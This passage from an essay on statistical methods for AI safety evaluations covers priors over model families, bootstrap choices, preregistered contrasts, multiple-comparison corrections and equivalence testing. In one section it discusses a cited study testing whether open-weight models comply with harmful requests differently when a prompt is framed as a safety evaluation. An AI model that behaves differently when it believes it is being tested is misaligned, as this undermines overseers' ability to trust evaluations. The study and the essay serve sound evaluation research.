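The main uncertainty here is how much families differ. Only the five family means and the prior on τ provide information about this; partial pooling adds none. The calculations below treat the noise variance as known and use a flat prior on δ. The prior on τ is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero.

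| Scale of the prior on τ | What the prior implies | 95% credible interval for δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | τ is very probably below 2 | −5.0 to −1.0 |
| 3 points | τ is very probably below 6 | −6.1 to +0.1 |
| 10 points | τ could be as large as 20 | −7.2 to +1.2 |

A researcher who expects families to respond alike would find clear evidence for B, but one with no firm expectation would not. The prior with a scale of 1 lowers the estimate of τ from 2.9 to about 2.1. Such a prior would be reasonable if earlier studies had measured small differences between families, but there are few such studies. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that prior information about model performance can be hard to elicit and to express as a distribution. With five families, researchers should therefore report the interval under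 several priors and explain their choice of main prior.

HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most developed tool for such models in AI evaluation. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it for evaluations with nested data, such as repeated answers to questions within subject areas, and name model families as one source of variation it can include. They say it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas their rule of thumb for conventional methods is at least 20 to 30 per group.

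That claim is plausible for groups with few observations each, because partial pooling uses data from the other groups to improve each group's estimate. The constructed study has a different problem. It has few families, but 7,200 responses from each, so its estimate for each family is already precise. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must also choose a prior, and with five groups that choice can determine the result.

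*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML 2026, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items and a cluster bootstrap. It covers question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates of performance. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

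Stable estimates are useful when each run is expensive, but a strong prior makes an estimate stable whether or not it is right. We can't tell from the factor of four how often the intervals contain the true value. The researchers also implemented all their models in HiBayES, so an independent comparison would be valuable, preferably one that simulates five or ten clusters and measures coverage.

### A p-value that rose from 0.025 to 0.18

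Two defensible methods can give very different results even with 20 clusters, as a recent safety study shows. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation. Their pilot used 20 tasks, each with two wordings and three framings: an evaluation, a live user's request and a neutral request. Models answered each version seven times.

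In one comparison, Burnat and Davidson used the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3-7B to test whether post-training changed the effect of the evaluation framing, relative to the neutral one, on harmful compliance. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by task gave a coefficient of −0.99 and p = 0.025. They then resampled whole tasks 1,000 times, refitted the regression each time and compared the resulting t-statistics with the original. This studentized bootstrap gave p = 0.18.

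Burnat and Davidson kept 0.025 as their main result. Harmful answers were rare, and some resamples contained so few that the regression's standard error became unstable and produced extreme t-statistics. They call this a known failure of the method. They also note that the coefficient was negative in 99.5% of the resamples, and they had chosen the regression in advance.

These are reasons to doubt 0.18, but they don't make 0.025 reliable. The 0.025 comes from the normal distribution, which gives p-values that are too small when there are only 20 clusters. Switching to the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom is alone enough to raise it to about 0.037. The rarity of harmful answers also affects the original standard error, since only 8 of the 20 tasks drew any from the post-trained model, and one task accounted for 29 of the 48. The share of negative resamples is weak support because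 it ignores uncertainty in the standard error. In the constructed study, 99.3% of the bootstrap averages are below zero, but the t test gives p = 0.08.

A third analysis, a Bayesian model, gave a 95% credible interval of −1.80 to −0.51, which is narrower than the regression's. Burnat and Davidson attribute this partly to the model's stronger assumptions and partly to an approximation that understates the tails. The model also includes a random intercept for each task but no random effect of framing, so its interval may be too narrow for the same reason as the interval from the intercept-only model of the 30 unsafe rates.

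The pilot is best read as suggesting an effect on harmful compliance, not establishing one. A sign-flip test on the 20 task-level differences would be a useful check, because it needs no standard error and its smallest possible p-value with 20 clusters is about two in a million. Burnat and Davidson plan a larger study with 480 tasks. The additional tasks will make the claim about tasks more precise, but they cannot extend it to other model families.

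### Leaving out one family at a time

Two further checks don't depend on choosing a test. The first is to leave out each family in turn and recalculate the average:

| Family left out | Its mean | Average of the other four | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −2.25 | −6.6 to +2.1 |
| 2 | −4 | −2.75 | −8.0 to +2.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −3.5 | −8.4 to +1.4 |
| 4 | +1 | −4.0 | −7.4 to −0.6 |
| 5 | −5 | −2.5 | −7.4 to +2.4 |

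The average favours B whichever single family is left out, but leaving out Family 4 would make the difference statistically significant. If the researchers later found a reason to exclude that family, such as a fault in its fine-tuning runs, readers would need to know that the difference was significant only without it.

The consistent sign is less reassuring than it may look, because any two of these averages share three families. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) repeats its analysis with each model left out and describes this as a check on sensitivity to the mix of models tested. Such a check does not show what would happen in a sixth family.

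If there are few clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting the estimates obtained by leaving out each cluster in turn. In their example, the estimated effect of the minimum wage on teenage employment was −0.0037 with all states included, −0.0053 without Texas and −0.0020 without New York. Leaving out any other state changed the estimate much less.

The second check is a plot with one row per family, a small dot for each base model, a larger dot for the family mean and a vertical line at zero. A final row can show the overall average with its t interval. In the constructed study, the dots would be close together within each family, but the families would be far apart. All nine models in Families 1, 2 and 5 would be at least three points to the left of zero, Family 3 would be close to zero, and no model in Family 4 would be to the left of zero. A developer can then look for the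 family most like their own model.

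## Registering a contrast before the runs

Applied to the same five family means, one method gave an interval that includes zero and others gave intervals that exclude it. Readers can rely on the choice of method only if the researchers made it before seeing the results.

### What registration fixes

Researchers register a contrast by fixing and dating its definition, analysis and decision rule before they see any outcome. A registered contrast is much narrower than a general hypothesis. Researchers could claim support for "B's data make models safer" from a lower unsafe rate on average, in most families, or only on disguised requests. A registered contrast is a single number, and researchers state in advance how they will calculate it and which values will count for or against the hypothesis.

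In an exploratory comparison, the researchers choose what to compare after seeing the outcomes. Suppose they notice that B's data help most when the prompt hides a harmful request in a story. They noticed this pattern because it stood out, and in a large data set something usually stands out by chance. The pattern may still be real, but only new data can test it.

Researchers who write their analysis plan after a pilot may already know the answer when they register it, even if they do so before the main runs. In the constructed study, seeds account for very little of the variance, so a pilot with one seed on the same fifteen base models would typically give an average within half a point of the average from three fresh seeds. To avoid this, researchers should run the pilot on base models from other families.

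*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four preregistered studies of where the gains from changing a harness come from. A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the token limit and the code that reads the answers. Before freezing the first plan, Xu and Chen ran a pilot on 700 separate items. After seeing how many answers were cut off or unreadable, they twice changed the set of primary comparisons for one hypothesis. They disclose this and add that the pilot had already shown the direction of two of their four hypotheses. The freeze still stopped them from fitting the rules to the test results, but their correct predictions of direction are weak evidence.

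In the fourth study, Xu and Chen forgot to record digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first replication run, so they call all of its results descriptive.

### How many analyses the constructed study allows

Without a registration, the researchers in the constructed study could choose among at least these options:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | All three, the first only, or all except runs that look faulty | 3 |
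| Judge | Either of two judge models | 2 |
| Prompts | All 400, direct requests only, or disguised requests only | 3 |
| Family grouping | By ancestry, by developer, or with successive versions separated | 3 |
| Interval | t over families, normal, bootstrap, or t over 15 base models | 4 |

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 analyses, and a researcher could argue for almost any of them. With the other choices fixed, three of the four intervals exclude zero. A one-sided test would also give a significant result (p = 0.04) if the researchers decided afterwards that they had been testing only for a reduction.

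The same freedom also produces false positives. If A's and B's data are equally safe, the normal interval with five families wrongly excludes zero 12% of the time. If the researchers analyse direct and disguised requests separately, and the two results are independent, at least one interval excludes zero 23% of the time. The results would probably be correlated, which lowers that figure, but the researchers have many other analyses to try. Even honest researchers who don't run all 216 will get more false positives if they keep checking their work after a disappointing result and stop after a pleasing one.

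In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras tested six frontier models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds (programs that organise a task into several model calls), collecting 62,808 observations. In a post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he describes two errors he nearly published. A bug in the code that read multiple-choice answers created a 48-percentage-point gap on one benchmark. If he had identified refusals by keywords instead of with a model judge, five findings would have been false or reversed. The second error is more worrying because keyword matching is a standard method that a researcher could have chosen in good faith.

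Gringras also ran 384 versions of his analysis. Running many versions shows readers how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but it does not replace a registered main analysis, because the researcher can still decide afterwards which versions to emphasise.

### A registration for the constructed study

Suppose the researchers had written a registration before any of the 90 fine-tuning runs. Its central item is the contrast, which they calculate in three steps. For each base model, they average the unsafe rate over the three seeds on each data set and subtract A's average from B's. They then average these differences over the base models in each family, and finally over the families:

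contrast = (1/5) × Σ_k [ (1/3) × Σ_m (B_km − A_km) ]

Here B_km and A_km are the seed-averaged unsafe rates of base model m in family k. Each family has a weight of one fifth and would keep it if the researchers had to drop a base model.

| Item | What the researchers fix |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average change in unsafe rate from fine-tuning on B's data set instead of A's, across open-weight families of the kind sampled, on these 400 prompts |
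| Families | Five named families and three named base models in each, with the exact version of the weights |
| Grouping rule | Models with shared pretrained weights form one family, as do models that one developer pretrained with largely the same recipe. A distilled model stays with the model whose weights it started from. Two alternative groupings appear beside the main result |
| Seeds | Seeds 1, 2 and 3 for every base model on each data set. All runs count, including odd ones |
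| Stopping rule | The study ends after 90 runs. Nobody compares A with B earlier or adds seeds later. The researchers repeat a run, with the same seed, only if the hardware fails before it finishes |
| Judge | One named model version with fixed instructions, which labels both sets of responses together in random order. Two people check 300 responses per data set without knowing which data set they come from |
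| Missing responses | A response without a label counts as unsafe. The researchers repeat the analysis with these responses counted as safe, and if the verdict changes, they report it as inconclusive |
| Interval | The t interval over the five family means, with 4 degrees of freedom |
| Smallest difference that matters | 2 percentage points |
| Companion measure | Over-refusal, the share of 200 harmless prompts that a model refuses |
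| Replication | The same contrast and rules on at least five new families, with new seeds, another judge and separately written code |

Researchers should base the two-point threshold on how the result will be used, not on the size of effect they hope to detect. At an unsafe rate of 20%, a two-point drop eliminates one in ten unsafe responses. The companion measure is necessary because a data set that made models refuse everything would reduce the unsafe rate to zero.

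The verdicts follow from the interval:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| B's data are safer | The 95% interval lies below zero and the estimate is −2 points or lower |
| A's data are safer | The 95% interval lies above zero and the estimate is +2 points or higher |
| No difference that matters | The 90% interval lies between −2 and +2 points |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

If B wins but the 95% interval for the change in over-refusal extends above +5 points, the researchers have to add that B's data may make models refuse harmless requests more often.

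The constructed results have an estimate of −3.0 points and a 95% interval from −6.6 to +0.6, which includes zero, so the verdict is inconclusive. The 90% interval, from −5.8 to −0.2, excludes zero, but the researchers have already committed to using it only to show that a difference is too small to matter.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for recording technical details. Researchers specify the complete prompts, including system messages and examples, and, for models accessed through an interface, the version and date of access. In the constructed study, this matters most for the judge.

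A replication requires separate code because of a problem that Xu and Chen found. An automated search had improved a model's harness, and the gain held up on a second set of questions. Later checks showed that the program had been sending the model the reference answers. Repeating the test through the same program could not have revealed this, because every call contained the same error. Xu and Chen then introduced known defects one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, the distortion reappeared on new data, although the way the defect worked largely guaranteed this in seven of the nine.

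They also set a rule for interpreting a replication, which suits the constructed study. The replication succeeds if it gives the same verdict, fails if it gives the opposite one, and is inconclusive otherwise.

### Comparing more than two generators

K generators form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four generators give six pairwise contrasts. If all four are equally safe and the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

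The tests are not independent, because B − A and C − A both use A's results. Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 studies in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. At least one of the six uncorrected tests was significant in 19.2% of the studies. That is below 26% but almost four times the intended rate.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of six contrasts needs a p-value of at most 0.0083. In the simulation it reduced the error rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. In a constructed example:

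| Contrast | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | Both |
| C − A | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | Holm |
| D − A | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | Holm |
| D − B | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | Neither |
| C − B | 0.300 | 0.0083 | Not reached | Neither |
| D − C | 0.600 | 0.0083 | Not reached | Neither |

A single analysis of variance can test whether all four generators are equal. It had an error rate of 5.2% in the simulation, but a significant result does not show which generators differ. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends following it with corrected pairwise tests.

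His real data show why the researchers have to register the exact procedure. Six models made 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, with accuracies of 29.1% and 25.3%. Under an equally defensible mixed model, the p-value for this pair was 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so a researcher who had not registered the procedure could have reported either result.

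Registering fewer contrasts is often better than correcting for many. If A is the current data set and B, C and D are possible replacements, only the three contrasts with A matter. The researchers could also register an order, such as B − A first and C − A second, and test each at the full 5% level until one is not significant. This controls the error rate without a correction, but they cannot claim anything about the contrasts after that one.

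### Decision rules that can succeed

A correction can set a threshold that no possible result would meet. With three contrasts, Bonferroni requires p ≤ 0.0167. The smallest possible p-value from a sign-flip test is 0.031 with six families and 0.016 with seven. The study therefore needs at least seven families, and even then B must beat A in all seven. Holm's method doesn't help, because it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value. Testing all six pairwise contrasts would require eight families.

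The t interval has no such floor, but the correction makes it much wider. With five families and three contrasts, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 3.96. If each contrast varied between families as much as B − A does in the constructed study, the average would have to be at least 5.2 points from zero, instead of 3.6, for the interval to exclude zero.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, found a similar problem in a rule they had already registered. Their audit checks whether a model does better on the published wording of test questions than on fresh rewrites, which could mean that it saw the questions in training. They report such an advantage only if two intervals exclude zero, one for the advantage and a wider one that allows for the rewrites being harder. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met the rule. But in simulations with a true advantage of ten points, the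 rule detected it in only 5% of audits on mathematics questions and 11% on science questions, while the first interval alone detected it in 96% and 100%. The ten negative results therefore rule out only very large advantages.

Opoku and Banahene now recommend that auditors report the detection rate of their own rule. They have registered a larger audit with a simulated detection rate of about 95% or more for each model at ten points, but have not yet run it. The researchers in the constructed study can estimate their own rule's detection rate before they register, using a guess at the variance between families.

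### Why an interval containing zero does not show equal safety

An interval that contains zero shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. The constructed interval, from −6.6 to +0.6 points, is also compatible with B's data preventing six unsafe responses per hundred.

A reader might make this mistake with Opoku and Banahene's results. They deliberately trained two small models on test questions, with ten seeds each, and measured how much this raised the models' advantage on the published wording. The advantage rose by 2.0 points in SmolLM2 (interval 0.6 to 3.4) and by 4.3 points in Qwen (interval −1.8 to 10.4). Qwen's estimate was twice as large, but its results varied about four times as much between runs. A reader who took Qwen's interval to mean "no effect" would conclude that training on the test questions affected only the model with the smaller estimate.

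To claim equal safety, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin m, the smallest difference that matters. The usual method, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests two hypotheses: that the true difference is −m or lower, and that it is +m or higher. If both are rejected at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the difference is smaller than m in either direction. Both are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. A 90% interval is enough because the true difference cannot be beyond both limits at once.

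In the constructed study, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either way, which is more than the two-point margin, so even an estimate of exactly zero would have been inconclusive. With the same variation between families, the researchers would need at least eight families to be able to show equivalence, and about 20 to have an 80% chance of showing it if the two data sets really were equally safe. They should say in the registration that a study of five families cannot establish equal safety at this margin unless families vary much less than expected.

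In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) hypothesized that the total fall in a model's uncertainty while it reasons is almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct, and registered a correlation below 0.10 in absolute value as the criterion for this null result. On 1,296 school mathematics problems, the main model's correlation was −0.018, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.07 to +0.04, which supports the null on that benchmark. On a harder benchmark, the correlation was +0.414. The criterion applied only to the estimate, which is adequate with 1,296 problems, but in a small study an estimate could fall below 0.10 by chance. Elsewhere, Cochran found an interval of −26 to +78 points for a difference in accuracy and correctly interpreted it as a sign of low power, not as evidence of no effect.

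Gringras registered a two-point margin to test whether scaffolds change safety. Two scaffolds, ReAct and multi-agent, stayed within it. He reports a formal equivalence result for the multi-agent scaffold in his post, but calls the result misleading because it averages over different models and benchmarks.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts and then combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, it changed the average over six models by only about two points, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. An equivalence verdict in the constructed study could likewise hide opposite effects in different families, which is another reason to publish the family means.

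Gringras also asked whether the four benchmarks support an overall safety ranking of the six models. He used a generalizability coefficient, which in its usual form is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_inter / b)

where V_model is the variance between models' overall levels of safety, V_inter is the variance due to models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and b is the number of benchmarks. A value near 1 means that a ranking by average score would largely carry over to similar benchmarks. The estimate was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752.

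*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* concludes from this that no composite safety score from these data is reliable and that reporting benchmarks separately is a mathematical necessity. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes values at which a composite score would be fairly reliable. The data give no evidence for an overall ranking, but they don't rule one out. The interval is wide despite more than 60,000 observations because the estimate depends on only six models and four benchmarks. To show that composite scores are unreliable, Gringras would need the interval's upper limit to be below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.5.

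### Seeds and clusters in registered plans

Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, have planned an analysis much like the one in the constructed registration. In their tasks, a model has to revise a small set of biological rules to allow for an exception, and a program checks the result. One study compares training on correct revisions with training on revisions that the checker rejected. The other compares second attempts with and without the checker's feedback. They have not yet run either study.

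Each study has one main contrast with a 97.5% interval, Bonferroni-corrected for two contrasts. The intervals are clustered by family, which here means a group of tasks built from the same source material, not a model family. To compute each interval, Cooper and colleagues will average the effects over three paired seeds and then resample the families with equal weight. A positive verdict requires an interval above zero, and a practically meaningful one also requires an estimate of at least five points. They will not drop any seed, and they will cancel the training comparison if the untrained model makes too few errors for training to correct.

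The planned interval leaves out most of the variation between training runs. The same three trained models per condition will attempt every task, so a lucky run would improve the results in all source families at once, and resampling those families would not reveal it. This is less of a problem in the constructed study, where each model family has its own training runs, so lucky seeds add to the spread between the family means. Cooper and colleagues could also resample seeds, as the Multi-Bootstrap does, though three seeds would give a poor estimate.

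Opoku and Banahene included seed variation when they replicated one of their own results. They had fine-tuned four small models on the published wording of 100 test questions, with one run per model, to see how much of the gain in accuracy carried over to rewrites of the same questions. For the replication, they chose three new seeds per model before the first run, and set the rules for pooling the runs and describing the result before reading any results. Over all 16 runs, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and 19 points on the rewrites, compared with questions left out of training. About 76% of the gain carried over, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The lower limit was 49.6% before rounding, so the registered rule required them to write that "a substantial share" of the gain carried over, rather than most of it.

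The twelve new runs did not narrow that interval, because every run used the same questions. They did show how much the result can depend on the seed. For one model, the gain on rewrites ranged from 5.5 to 21.5 points.

In earlier registrations, Opoku and Banahene had forbidden extra seeds to stop anyone from repeating an experiment until it gave a convenient answer. They overrode that rule for an experiment on science questions, after committing to report every new run. The registered run had given an effect of 23.8 points, and the three new ones gave 17.9, 20.4 and 19.5. Under the rule, they would have published only the highest of these four figures. A better stopping rule sets the number of seeds in advance and requires all of them to be reported.

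### Can anyone verify a registration?

Language-model experiments are often cheap and private, so a researcher could run a study, look at the results, register a matching prediction and then present the study as if it had been run afterwards. Fourteen independent attempts at a comparison with no true difference give a better than even chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Registering the plan in a public archive before publication doesn't prove that it was written before the first run.

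This objection is correct, but it applies to some parts of a plan more than others. In the constructed study, a researcher would gain little from private reruns with new seeds, because they typically move the average by only 0.3 points. The researcher would gain far more by secretly testing nine families and registering the most favourable of the 126 possible sets of five.

The best protection is to test on something that did not exist when the researchers registered their plan. Xu and Chen credit another team with confirming its result on the first eligible model released after its plan, and call this a stronger standard than their own. The researchers in the constructed study could commit to testing the next two open-weight families released. An outside group could also hold back the prompts or carry out the final runs.

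Even a registration that nobody can verify helps honest researchers, because they too are prone to adjusting an analysis after seeing the results. Three of Gringras's five directional predictions were wrong, and in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* he credits registration with keeping him from quietly rearranging them afterwards.

### Does registration block discovery?

Researchers can still analyse their data however they like after registering, as long as they label unplanned results as exploratory. Gringras made what may be his most useful finding by accident, while investigating why map-reduce had lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. The map-reduce scaffold had been removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. When he then gave five models the items from a bias benchmark as open-ended questions, the share of safe answers rose from 83% to 99.2%. He registered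 a second experiment with 18 tests that could have contradicted the explanation. Fifteen passed, three passed partially and none failed.

A rigid plan can still do harm if it contains a mistake. Opoku and Banahene had registered a limit of 320 tokens per answer, which cut off up to 41% of one model's answers to the mathematics questions. They announced a rerun with 768 tokens before starting it, and published both sets of results, with the registered set as primary. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 71% to 93%, but the audit's conclusion did not change. Researchers can correct most mistakes this way if they date each change and state which results they had already seen.
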